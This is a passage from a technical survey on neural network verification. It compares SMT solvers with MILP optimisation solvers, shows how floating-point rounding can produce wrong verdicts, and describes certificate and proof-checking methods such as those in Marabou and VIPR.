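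SMT solvers compute with exact fractions because their verdicts often become steps in proofs, where even a tiny rounding error can let a false statement pass as a theorem. Exact arithmetic can be slow, because numerators and denominators may grow with every pivot. Optimisation solvers use fixed-size floating-point numbers, which the processor rounds after each operation. This rounding is acceptable in a delivery plan, for example, because overloading a truck by a millionth of a kilogram does no harm, and the demand figures behind the plan were probably estimates anyway.

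SMT and MILP solvers also have different workloads. King estimates that a typical SMT problem requires tens or hundreds of thousands of calls to the theory solver, most of them easy. The theory solver's speed at adding constraints, detecting conflicts and backtracking therefore matters far more than its speed at arithmetic. A MILP solver also solves a series of related linear programs as it branches, but it chooses their order itself. Each program can be very large, so lengthy preparation such as presolve is worthwhile.

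SMT solvers work best on formulas with many layers of "and", "or" and "not" and simple arithmetic. In a network query, by contrast, each unstable ReLU adds a two-way choice, and only the arithmetic connects these choices. In fully connected layers that arithmetic is also dense, meaning most coefficients are not zero. In this respect, a network query is more like an optimisation problem than a typical query about software.

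A theory solver has to identify the conflicting constraints behind every inconsistency it finds, whereas the main evidence from an optimisation solver is a dual bound that matches the best solution found. Many optimisation solvers can also report conflicting constraints, but their users need this mainly to repair a faulty model.

The common file formats reflect the same priorities. An SMT-LIB file can nest logical operators to any depth and state a number such as 1/3 exactly. MPS, an old format that most optimisation solvers read, lists the coefficients of each constraint, the bounds on each variable and which variables must be whole numbers. Its basic form has no "or" operator, and its decimals can only approximate 1/3.

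### How each community keeps score

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, ranks them by how many benchmark problems they solve within a time limit, with some weighting. The 2026 rules (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*) divide the competition into five tracks. In the incremental track, a program sends the solver one command at a time, as a verification tool would. Two other tracks require evidence for the solver's verdict, either a solution for each satisfiable formula or an unsat core, which is a contradictory subset of the constraints, for each unsatisfiable formula. Under the 2025 rules (SMT-COMP, 2025), an unsat core earned no point if no solver could verify it.

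An extended version of another team's solver can win only if it beats the original by at least 10% on PAR-2, a measure based on running times that counts each unsolved problem as taking twice the time limit.

In optimisation, speed is the main measure. Mittelmann, in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, compares solvers by the shifted geometric mean of their running times. For times c1 to cN and a shift s, usually 10 seconds, Mittelmann's talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* gives the formula

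((c1 + s) · (c2 + s) · … · (cN + s))^(1/N) − s.

Suppose a solver takes 1 second on one problem and 1,000 seconds on another. The ordinary average is about 500 seconds, almost all of it from the longer run. The geometric mean is 32 seconds, but it would drop to 10 if the solver cut the shorter run to 0.1 seconds, a saving that hardly any user would notice. The shifted geometric mean, with a shift of 10 seconds, would drop only from 95 seconds to 91.

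Mittelmann keeps separate benchmarks for finding a feasible point of a linear program, for finding an optimal corner, and for detecting that a MILP has no solution. The infeasibility benchmark is the closest to the task of proving a property of a network. The benchmarks no longer include several leading commercial solvers. After a dispute in 2018, the owners of CPLEX and Xpress demanded that Mittelmann remove their results, and Gurobi withdrew in August 2024.

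The main MILP benchmark uses problems from MIPLIB 2017, the collection in which Rothberg measured Gurobi's heuristics. In *MIPLIB 2017*, Bastubbe, Linderoth and colleagues describe choosing the collection's problems from 5,721 candidates and setting aside 240 for benchmarking. According to MIPLIB, numerical stability was one of the criteria for selecting the 240. This makes speed comparisons fairer, but the benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how solvers behave on numerically difficult problems.

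VNN-COMP, the competition for network verifiers, is closer to the SMT model. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct verdict within the time limit earns 10 points, regardless of speed, and that a wrong one loses 150, as many as fifteen correct verdicts earn.

### CPLEX inside an SMT solver

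Optimisation solvers have had decades of engineering, so it seems wasteful for SMT researchers to write their own simplex code. Faure, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2008), in *SAT modulo the theory of linear arithmetic*, tested the alternative. They took the SMT solver Barcelogic and replaced its exact theory solver with CPLEX 11, a commercial optimisation solver, or with the open-source GLPK 4.25. Both could add and remove constraints and explain inconsistencies, as a theory solver must. But CPLEX gave the wrong answer on this system of six constraints:

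- −x − y + u ≤ 0
- −u + z ≤ 0
- −t + y ≤ 0
- −11z + v + 11t ≤ 0
- 11x − v ≤ −0.00001
- x ≥ 0.00001

CPLEX wrongly reported that the system was satisfiable. Multiplying each of the first three constraints by 11 and adding the fourth and fifth cancels all the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −0.00001, a contradiction. The Farkas multipliers are 11 for each of the first three constraints, 1 for the fourth and fifth, and 0 for the last.

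Faure and colleagues attribute the error to floating-point arithmetic. Feasibility tolerances make such errors easy to produce. If a solver lets each of the five constraints be exceeded by a small amount d, the violations, weighted by the multipliers, add up to 35d. The contradiction disappears once 35d reaches 0.00001, at a d of about 0.0000003. Optimisation solvers commonly allow violations of 0.000001, more than three times as much.

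The team therefore used an exact solver to check the two kinds of answer that could lead to a wrong verdict. When CPLEX found a solution for a complete assignment, the program tested that solution against every constraint and called the exact solver if the test failed. When CPLEX reported an inconsistency, the program requested an explanation and passed only the constraints in that explanation to the exact solver. If they were consistent, the search continued as though CPLEX had found no conflict, unless the assignment was already complete, in which case the exact solver checked the whole assignment.

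The tests used about 500 problems in linear real arithmetic from the SMT-LIB library. In more than 75% of them, under 2% of CPLEX's answers were wrong. Even this rate would be dangerous without checks, because a search with 10,000 calls could get up to 200 wrong answers, and one false report of inconsistency can hide the only solution. Checking took little time compared with running CPLEX, so the team expected the combination to be faster than their exact solver.

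CPLEX was no faster than the exact solver, and on some problems it was slower. This could have been luck, because the SAT solver searches differently when theory solvers return different solutions or explanations. The team ruled this out by running both solvers on the same sequence of checks, with the exact solver guiding the search. CPLEX was still slower overall, and changing its settings did not help.

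They explain that CPLEX was designed for other work. The SMT problems had at most thousands of constraints and hundreds of variables, and simplex could settle most checks in a few iterations. Optimisation users seldom need to add and remove constraints quickly or to get explanations, so CPLEX's developers had little reason to make these operations fast. The experiment used solvers from 2008, so it cannot show how current versions would perform. It also used SMT benchmarks, which network queries only partly resemble.

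### Floating-point simplex as a guide

A floating-point solver can save an exact solver work even if nobody trusts its answers. Monniaux's 2009 paper *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure* uses GLPK to choose where an exact simplex search should start. The exact solver takes from GLPK a list of which variables are basic and at which bound each non-basic variable sits. This list contains no rounded numbers, so it is more useful here than GLPK's numerical solution, which usually lies very slightly outside the feasible region. The exact solver pivots until its tableau matches the list, then continues by its ordinary rules.

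The exact solver confirms GLPK's answer at once if it is right and otherwise keeps searching, so GLPK's errors can slow the solver down but can't make its result wrong. The exact solver needed no further pivots on 77% of 5,736 unsatisfiable sets of constraints from verification problems. The method made a simple textbook solver about as fast as the SMT solvers of the time on verification problems, and faster on dense ones.

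Besson (2010), in *On using an inexact floating-point LP solver for deciding linear arithmetic*, used GLPK to search for the Farkas multipliers instead. The program uses GLPK's result only to determine which multipliers are zero, then recalculates the others with exact fractions. This produced a correct proof for every unsatisfiable problem in the tests. On the verification problems, the program was up to three times slower than Yices but faster than two other SMT solvers. On random dense problems, it was faster than all three.

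These tests used isolated sets of constraints, and the results were less encouraging inside a complete SMT solver. In *Experiments on the feasibility of using a floating-point simplex*, De Oliveira and Monniaux first ran GLPK alongside OpenSMT's exact simplex on 634 problems. The two disagreed on only 852 of 38.6 million checks, and GLPK was 14% faster. But when they let GLPK guide the exact solver, the total time rose from 11.1 to 13.4 hours. The combination solved 8 problems that the original could not, but failed on 37 that the original solved.

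Their measurements support the explanation by Faure and colleagues. The average problem had 500 variables and 200 constraints and needed 60,000 checks, each taking about half a millisecond. Exact arithmetic also took less computation than one might expect, because the fractions in these problems stayed small. OpenSMT uses ordinary machine integers until a number no longer fits, which happened for only 0.007% of the numbers.

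In 2014, King, Barrett and Tinelli combined the two kinds of solver in *Leveraging Linear and Mixed Integer Programming for SMT*. Their version of the SMT solver CVC4 starts with exact simplex and calls the linear programming solver GLPK only if 200 pivots have not settled the check. It rounds each value from GLPK to a nearby simple fraction, or to a bound if one is very close, and then tries to confirm the result exactly. On the 652 problems in real arithmetic, it called GLPK for only 59. It solved 645, compared with 636 for CVC4 alone. All nine extra problems came from a family derived from MIPLIB, a library of optimisation problems.

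The gain was larger for integer problems without disjunctions, where GLPK's MILP solver raised the number solved from 1,068 to 1,249 out of 1,303. To confirm that a problem had no solution, CVC4 had to repeat GLPK's branching and cutting planes in exact arithmetic, which worked in 425 of 652 attempts across all the integer problems. In one family, whose coefficients varied enormously in size, it worked in only 3 of 178 attempts. GLPK loosens each bound in proportion to the bound's size, which often led it to wrong conclusions on these problems.

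The results on dense problems are the most relevant to neural networks. A trained network has dense layers and weights with many digits, so the numerators and denominators in exact arithmetic are likely to grow quickly. Floating-point simplex should therefore help more than it did on the usual SMT benchmarks.

### Borrowing in both directions

SMT solvers can also optimise. In optimisation modulo theories, the solver looks for a solution of a formula that maximises or minimises some quantity. One method, implemented in the SMT solver MathSAT, alternates between search and simplex. In the running example, without a threshold for y, the SAT solver might first choose the active phase for both ReLUs. Phase two of simplex then finds that y can reach 2. The solver adds the constraint y > 2 and continues. Once it has refuted all four combinations of phases, it has proved that the maximum is 2. The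 user then learns by how much a property holds or fails, as well as whether it holds.

Other ideas from optimisation help SMT solvers reach a yes-or-no answer. The usual simplex method in SMT solvers repairs one violated bound at a time and can need many pivots on hard problems. In *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, King, Barrett and Dutertre instead minimise the total amount by which variables violate their bounds, as optimisation solvers often do in phase one. Their method did about as well as the usual one on most problems and noticeably better on some that needed many pivots. For integer arithmetic, *A Practical Approach to SMT(LA(Z))* describes a theory solver that combines many techniques in layers, an approach inspired by MILP solvers.

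MILP solvers, in turn, have adopted conflict analysis from SAT solvers. When the relaxation at a node has no solution, the solver uses the Farkas multipliers, as PICID does, to find the branching decisions responsible. It can then add a constraint that forbids this combination in the rest of the tree. For example, if p1 = 1 and p2 = 1 cannot both hold, the new constraint is p1 + p2 ≤ 1.

A linear constraint can also express more than a clause. For 0-1 variables, the inequality p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 ≤ 2 is equivalent to four clauses, one for each set of three variables that cannot all be 1. *SAT-Based Techniques for Integer Linear Constraints* (Nieuwenhuis, 2015) outlines integer solvers that learn full linear constraints.

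### Reusing a search tree

SMT solvers are built to move quickly from one check to the next. MILP solvers can do something similar between whole problems by warm-starting, which means beginning a search with information from an earlier one. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied warm-starting to robustness queries about three small digit classifiers. It used SYMPHONY, an open-source MILP solver that can save its search tree and cutting planes.

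The saved tree is most useful if only the right-hand sides of the constraints change. The solution of each relaxation then provides a formula for a bound that is valid for any right-hand sides, so the solver has a bound for the new problem before it starts searching. Changing ε affects only the right-hand sides if the big-M constants stay the same. A different image or network can also change the coefficients, in which case the solver can reuse the branching decisions, but the old bounds and cutting planes may be invalid.

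| Difference between the two queries | Average time from scratch (s) | Average time with warm start (s) |
|---|---|---|
| ε, both queries UNSAT | 503–730 | 16–83 |
| ε, both queries SAT | 142 | 731 |
| image | 1,333–1,804 | 65–295 |
| network | 978 | 350 |

Warm-starting between UNSAT queries cut the average time by 89% to 97%, depending on the network. Starting from an UNSAT query also let SYMPHONY solve 170 queries that had exceeded the one-hour limit from scratch. Between SAT queries, warm-starting made 116 of 120 cases slower. The search tree from an earlier query helps the solver rule out cases again, but a SAT query needs only one counterexample, which the solver may find sooner without the old tree. The benefit across networks was uneven, with 54 of 133 cases faster and 43 slower.

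These savings are much larger than those Elsaleh and colleagues obtained by reusing learned conflicts in Marabou, but the baselines differ. Bosman and colleagues stress that theirs is not state of the art, and they did not use the bound tightening of modern verifiers. When tight bounds settle most queries without branching, as they did for one of Tjeng and colleagues' networks, there is almost no search tree to reuse. Warm-starting is therefore most promising for queries that still need a long search after bound tightening.

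### A property language derived from SMT-LIB

Bosman and colleagues had to convert their queries from one community's format to the other's. They wrote each property in VNN-LIB, the standard language for properties of networks, and used Marabou and Gurobi to convert the query to MPS. VNN-LIB began as a subset of SMT-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) places it within the part of SMT-LIB for linear real arithmetic. The network is in a separate file in ONNX format. For the running example, the negated property is the single line `(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))`, and four similar lines give the bounds on the inputs.

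This simplicity made the language easy to adopt, but Cordeiro and colleagues list several drawbacks. A file could refer to only one network and could not mention its hidden neurons. Users had to negate their properties by hand, and a robustness property for one small image took a couple of thousand lines. The language also had no formal definition, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files.

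*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds a formal grammar, types and a mathematical definition of what a query means. A query can now involve several networks, or several applications of the same one, so users can state that two networks give similar outputs. It can also refer to hidden layers and to networks with more than one input or output. ONNX still has no formal semantics, so the standard defines the information it requires about a network in general terms and leaves the details to the network format.

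Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a version in the new language. Verifiers could read most of these files and used the old version when a file contained a construct they did not support.

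## Rounding, wrong verdicts and checkable answers

A solver that rounds its numbers can give a wrong verdict when the threshold in a query is close to the network's true maximum. In the running example, y reaches its maximum of 2 at the input (1, 0), so the query y ≥ 2.0000001 is UNSAT. An optimisation solver with a feasibility tolerance of 0.000001, the default in Gurobi, may still return (1, 0) and answer SAT, because y misses the threshold there by only 0.0000001.

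The solver applies this tolerance to every constraint, and the violations add up, as in the system that CPLEX got wrong. Suppose both ReLUs are active and every constraint is off by one millionth in the direction that allows the highest threshold. The excess in x1 contributes two millionths, because y = 2·x1. The two weighted sums contribute two more, the two ReLUs another two, and the output and the threshold one each. The solver could then accept any threshold up to 2.000008. In a deep network, each layer also multiplies the previous layer's errors by its weights, so the total can be far larger than the tolerance.

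MILP solvers have a second tolerance, for whole-number requirements. Gurobi by default accepts a value within 0.00001 of a whole number, so p = 0.00001 counts as 0. With u = 2, the big-M constraint a ≤ u·p then lets the output of an inactive ReLU rise to 0.00002, which hardly matters. With u = 100,000, it could rise to 1. At the input (1, −1), where the true outputs of the two ReLUs are 0 and 2, the solver could then set a1 to 1, which makes y = 3, and answer SAT to the query y ≥ 2.5, although the property holds by a margin of 0.5. Tight bounds therefore help prevent wrong verdicts as well as saving time.

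In all these cases the solver wrongly answers SAT, and running the network on the reported input exposes the mistake. A wrong UNSAT answer is more dangerous because it comes with no input to try. This can happen if rounding makes a bound slightly too tight, or if a verifier misreads the solver's output. By default, Gurobi stops once the incumbent and the dual bound are within 0.01% of each other. When maximising y, it could stop with an incumbent of 1.9999 and a dual bound of 2. A verifier that treated 1.9999 as the maximum would answer UNSAT to the query y ≥ 1.99995, which is wrong if the true maximum is 2. Using the dual bound instead avoids this error.

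### Which network a verdict describes

Even a solver that never rounds may be answering a different question from the one its user cares about. A verdict can be about:

- the network over the real numbers, where every sum and product is exact
- the network in one floating-point format, such as 32-bit numbers, with rounding after each operation
- the deployed program, which runs on particular hardware and may add the same numbers in a different order each time

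When an SMT solver uses exact real arithmetic, its answer applies only to the network as computed with real numbers. To get an answer for a floating-point format, the user must encode the rounding in the formula, for example with the SMT theory of floating-point numbers. That answer holds only for the order of operations written in the formula. But *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) notes that the SMT-based network verifiers in use at the time all relied on inexact floating-point arithmetic for speed.

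Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use two short sums to show that the result of a floating-point calculation can depend on the number format and the order of operations. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent 2^24 + 1, but to 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit format cannot represent 2^53 + 1, so 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

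Every neuron computes a sum, and parallel hardware splits long sums into parts that may finish in a different order on each run. Even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, counting different groupings but not swaps that cannot affect the result.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its verdicts are right for the real-number network, and practically sound if they are right for the deployed one. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Their proof covers interval arithmetic, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Applied to (2^53 − 2^53) + 1, this method gives the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer. A program that adds the 1 first outputs 0, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, its interval would have been [0, 2], which contains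 both results.

The team also built classifiers that behave well in exact real arithmetic but change their predictions in a particular deployment environment. Every verifier tested gave wrong verdicts on these classifiers. The team knew of no verifier that was sound for programs whose order of operations varies.

Such networks are built deliberately, and rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually small. A standard result in numerical analysis bounds the error when a program multiplies n inputs by weights and adds the products in 32-bit arithmetic. Whatever the order of addition, the result differs from the exact sum by at most about n·2^−24 times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 784 inputs, with absolute values that add up to 10, the bound is about 0.0005. A verifier could carry these bounds through the layers and check that the margin exceeds the total error bound.

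Optimisation has an advantage over a bare yes or no because it gives the size of the margin. A margin of 0.5 probably leaves enough room for rounding, but an UNSAT answer doesn't show whether the margin is 0.5 or 0.0000001. The margin needed also depends on how the program computes its sums. Jia and Rinard note that rounding errors are larger in some fast methods for image networks, such as Winograd convolution, which rearrange the whole calculation.

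Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order, because fixed-point sums are the same in any order as long as nothing overflows. Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible way to achieve practical soundness. The bit-vector encoding that Sena and colleagues used for quantised networks describes fixed-point arithmetic exactly.

### Verifiers misled by rounding

Jia and Rinard showed that such errors can invalidate verdicts on ordinary trained networks. They tested MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, with Gurobi as its solver. The networks classified handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and had been trained to be robust. The tests covered five of the ways that PyTorch, a neural network library, can compute the same image-processing layer, on CPUs and GPUs.

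For each of the five, they found pairs of images that contradict the verifier's result. MIPVerify certified the network as robust throughout a small region around the first image, but the running network classified the second image, which lay in that region, differently.

The margins in these cases were smaller than the rounding error. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by at most a millionth, the outputs fluctuated erratically even though every ReLU stayed in the same phase, so rounding must have been the cause. The five implementations rounded differently, and each needed its own search for counterexamples.

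An attack is easier if the attacker can also choose the network's weights. Under that assumption, Jia and Rinard also obtained wrong results from CROWN, an incomplete verifier. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the MILP solver that a complete verifier depends on. Szász and colleagues point out that their own attack differs because it works even if all the verifier's results about the real-number network are correct.

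How much these findings matter depends on who supplies the network and the inputs. A company that trains its own network and finds comfortable margins is at less risk than one that accepts an outsider's network because a verifier approved it. Jia and Rinard argue that adjusting a verifier's settings cannot solve the problem, and that the verifier must either model the rounding or allow for it conservatively.

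### How wrong verdicts come to light

The organisers of VNN-COMP usually do not know the right answer to a problem in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that answered SAT has to provide a valid counterexample. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample to the loosened version.

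The 2026 rules check the input against the original region without any tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing networks, and compare the outputs with the query:

- If the outputs also satisfy the query exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered UNSAT is wrong.
- If the outputs satisfy the query only within 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer does not count against tools that answered UNSAT.

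For the query y ≥ 2.0000001, the input (1, 0) falls under the second rule, so the tool that returned it would get full points, as would a tool that correctly answered UNSAT. The input (1.000001, 0) gives an output of 2.000002, which is above the threshold, but the organisers would reject it because x1 may not exceed 1.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime itself uses floating-point arithmetic, so a counterexample very close to the threshold might be classified differently on another machine. Fixing the software version makes the decision repeatable, but the decision still depends on the implementation.

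This procedure exposes a wrong UNSAT answer only if some tool finds a counterexample. On the hardest problems, one verifier may answer UNSAT when no other tool can confirm or refute the result. *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses networks trained to have known counterexamples that the usual attacks fail to find, so any verifier that answers UNSAT on these problems is wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in several leading verifiers.

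*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version of it used in that year's competition. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN proposed this version, using simple networks built from operations that most tools support. All of its problems are SAT, so it can reveal that a verifier is unsound but cannot show that a verifier is sound, and a tool that times out on every problem passes.

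Another benchmark from the same competition, SAT-ReLU, has 50 SAT and 50 UNSAT problems with known answers. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) ran five verifiers on nine of these problems, with five minutes for each. They switched off the attacks that many tools use to look for counterexamples before starting a proof.

α,β-CROWN wrongly answered UNSAT on two of the nine problems, in one case only when running on an ordinary processor. The GPU version of another verifier, PyRAT, made the same mistake on the same two problems. In the competition, with attacks switched on, α,β-CROWN had given no wrong answers on this benchmark. An attack that finds a counterexample first can thus hide an error in the proof method.

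Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, but their experiment does not isolate the cause, and an ordinary programming error could produce the same answers. They also compared Gurobi with an interval-based solver on a system of equations with sines and cosines. Gurobi's solution lay outside the intervals guaranteed to contain the exact solution, but only by about 3·10^−14. This confirms that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, as its tolerances already imply, but gives little information about how often its verdicts are wrong.

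### A wrong verdict without a rounding error

Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, report wrong verdicts whose cause is unrelated to rounding. They study a different kind of robustness, in which an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 28 × 28 image. Their verifier, FocusBranch, groups these choices into large sets and tries to prove each set safe with quickly computed linear bounds. It splits any set it cannot prove safe, and uses a MILP solver for those it cannot split further.

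On 13 image classifiers, FocusBranch verified 2,799 of the 3,189 problems with no known counterexample. Its soundness theorem assumes that the MILP solver is sound. The implementation uses Gurobi, so for some problems the proof depends on Gurobi's arithmetic.

Deng and colleagues left auto_LiRPA, a library for computing bounds on a network's outputs, out of their comparison because it had reported some networks as verified on images for which attacks or other verifiers had found counterexamples. They blame the implementation and consider the underlying method sound. The code for this kind of robustness assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1, even if the user specifies a different range. Many networks take standardised inputs, which have been shifted and rescaled. A common standardisation for handwritten digits turns the range from 0 to 1 into about −0.42 to 2.82, so the code would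 ignore more than half of the values that an attacker could choose.

Exact arithmetic would not have prevented this error, because the program was proving a statement about the wrong region. To catch both kinds of mistake, the user needs an answer that a separate program can check against the original query.

### Checking a SAT answer and an UNSAT answer

A SAT answer is easy to check by running the network on the witness. This check covers only the implementation that ran it, so a user who cares about the deployed program should test the witness there. Repeating the calculation with exact fractions checks the witness for the real-number network. This is always possible if the witness consists of fractions, since the stored weights are fractions too and a ReLU network only multiplies, adds and compares.

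Checking an UNSAT answer requires a certificate that covers the whole input region. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. At the time, they knew of no other network verifier that produced proofs. Their certificate is a tree that records how the verifier split the query into cases. Each split sets one ReLU to active on one branch and inactive on the other. Every branch ends with a list of multipliers that proves, by Farkas's lemma, that the remaining linear constraints contradict each other.

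For the running query y ≥ 2.5, three equations hold in every case:

- E1: x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
- E2: x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
- E3: a1 + a2 − y = 0

If the first ReLU is active, the split adds the equation A1: z1 − a1 = 0. If the second is active, it adds A2: z2 − a2 = 0. An inactive ReLU has an output of 0. A complete certificate needs only the following four rows:

| Phases | Equations to add up | Their sum | Greatest possible value of the left side |
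|---|---|---|---|
| both active | E1, E2, E3, A1, A2 | 2·x1 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| first active, second inactive | E1, E3, A1 | x1 + x2 + a2 − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| first inactive, second active | E2, E3, A2 | x1 − x2 + a1 − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| both inactive | E3 | a1 + a2 − y = 0 | 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 |

In each row, the left side must equal 0 but cannot, so the case has no solution. Every multiplier here is 0 or 1, but in general multipliers can be any number, including negative ones, because the constraints being combined are equations.

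### How Marabou builds its proofs

Producing the multipliers takes little extra work because simplex already combines equations whenever it pivots. Marabou records how to build each row of the tableau from the original equations. If a row shows a contradiction, that row's record contains the multipliers.

A verifier may tighten variable bounds thousands of times during a search. Storing a separate proof for each change would take too much memory, and many of the changes play no part in the final contradiction. Marabou therefore keeps two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When a bound changes, Marabou updates the corresponding list so that the new bound can be derived directly from the original bounds and those added by splits.

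Some deductions depend on the shape of the ReLU and do not follow from linear equations alone. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, the weighted sum it takes as input is also at most 5. Marabou stores each such deduction as a lemma, with the name of the rule and the multipliers that justify the bound it starts from. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Lemmas can shorten a proof. With the lemma a2 ≤ 2, the certificate for the running example no longer needs to split the second ReLU when the first is inactive, so three cases are enough.

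The checker first compares the root of the tree with the original query. It then confirms that each split covers both phases of a ReLU, that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and that the multipliers at the end of each branch produce a contradiction. It needs no division and does not have to decide where to search.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the 45 collision-avoidance networks, with four properties for each. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries. The certificates for those 113 queries contained more than 1.46 million final cases, about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected the proofs of only 77 cases, spread over 16 queries. The SMT solver cvc5 then showed that all 77 were UNSAT, taking less than 20 seconds for each, so Marabou's verdicts were right in these cases even though the multipliers were wrong.

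This is a better use of an SMT solver than giving it the whole query, which cvc5 failed to solve in the later experiments with PICID. Once Marabou has fixed enough phases, the remaining problems are small enough to solve with slower but more reliable arithmetic.

Producing proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the queries. The experiments ran without the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% may not include the time lost by leaving them out. The proofs also do not cover preprocessing, in which Marabou simplifies the query before the search begins, so an error there could still lead to a wrong verdict.

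Certificates can also become very large, because the number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Formats other than Marabou's probably have this problem too. If every UNSAT query had a certificate of polynomial size that a program could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most theorists believe the two classes are different.

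### Verified checkers

A proof checker is much simpler than a verifier, but it can still contain bugs. Isac and colleagues treat theirs as trusted code. Developers can instead prove the checker correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

*Extending a Verified Simplex Algorithm* (Thiemann, 2018) compares this approach with proving an entire solver correct. A verified checker is easier to build, and the solver that searches for the proof can use any optimisation, even an unreliable one. But the solver and the checker must agree exactly on what the certificate means. Thiemann describes connecting a tool that proves programs terminate to CeTA, a verified checker. The certificates listed Farkas multipliers without the inequalities they belonged to, and the two programs agreed on the order of the inequalities only after several rounds of changes to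 both.

A verified solver avoids this problem because it needs no certificate. Thiemann extended an existing simplex program that follows Dutertre and de Moura's method and was verified in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The new version can add constraints one at a time, backtrack and return a contradictory subset of the constraints, as a DPLL(T) solver requires. The program and its proofs are almost 10,000 lines long.

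CeTA's own SMT solver was still basic. It listed every possible case of a formula before calling simplex, which for a ReLU query would mean listing every combination of phases. For now, a verified checker is therefore more practical for networks. Desmartin, Isac and others have since written one in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, to check Marabou's proofs.

### Certificates from MILP solvers

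Branch and bound also produces a tree of cases, so a MILP solver can justify its answer in much the same way. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy introduced a certificate format called VIPR in 2017. A VIPR certificate lists the original constraints and then adds new ones step by step. A step can combine earlier constraints with multipliers, round a constraint whose variables must be whole numbers, or assume one side of a split. Another step removes the assumptions once both sides lead to the same conclusion. An exact version of the open-source solver SCIP can write certificates in this format.

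In the running example, with l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, the certificate would start by splitting on whether p1 ≤ 0 or p1 ≥ 1:

- If p1 ≤ 0, then a1 ≤ 2·p1 gives a1 ≤ 0. The constraints a2 ≤ 2·p2 and p2 ≤ 1 give a2 ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2.
- If p1 ≥ 1 and p2 ≤ 0, then a1 ≤ z1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≤ 0, so y ≤ 2.
- If p1 ≥ 1 and p2 ≥ 1, then a1 ≤ z1 and a2 ≤ z2, so y ≤ 2·x1 ≤ 2.

Since p1 and p2 must be whole numbers, these cases cover everything, and y ≤ 2 holds without assumptions. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

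Proofs for larger problems must justify each cutting plane as well, and presolve may change the problem before the search begins. Exact solvers are more reliable but slower. In 2020, Jia and Rinard wrote that exact and conservative MILP solvers had limited performance and that nobody had yet applied them to network verification.

A MILP certificate also covers only the encoded problem. If a verifier has computed a bound u that is too small, the solver could produce a valid proof that the encoding has no solution even though the network has a counterexample. A complete certificate must therefore include proofs of the bounds used in the big-M constraints.

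### What GPU-based tools leave uncertified

Many of the fastest verifiers run mostly on GPUs. They compute linear bounds layer by layer and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as using 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, with Gurobi for some benchmarks. Such tools usually give no certificate with an UNSAT answer, so the user has to trust the rounding, the code that computes the bounds and any MILP solver involved.

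Directed rounding, as in interval arithmetic, would remove the rounding problem for the real-number network, but Tsao and Talbot point out that PyTorch gives programs no control over the direction of rounding. PyRAT therefore guarantees floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU. It is much slower there, partly because the CPU has to keep switching between rounding up and rounding down. In the test with nine SAT-ReLU problems, the CPU version solved only one within the time limit.

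Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, performs interval arithmetic with directed rounding on a GPU. It gave no wrong answers, but it solved only two of the nine problems, both small and satisfiable, and proved no properties.

Certificates could let verifiers keep the speed of ordinary GPU arithmetic. Each linear bound is a combination of simpler inequalities, so a verifier could save its case splits and multipliers and leave the exact calculation to a separate checker. If rounding had made a multiplier slightly wrong, the checker would usually get a slightly looser bound, which might still prove the property. The checker would also have to read the original network file and property itself, because a verifier that misreads the input range, as auto_LiRPA did, can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. The certificate would still apply only to the network computed in exact real arithmetic,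 unless it also included an allowance for rounding in the deployed program.

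## Verifiers that combine the two approaches

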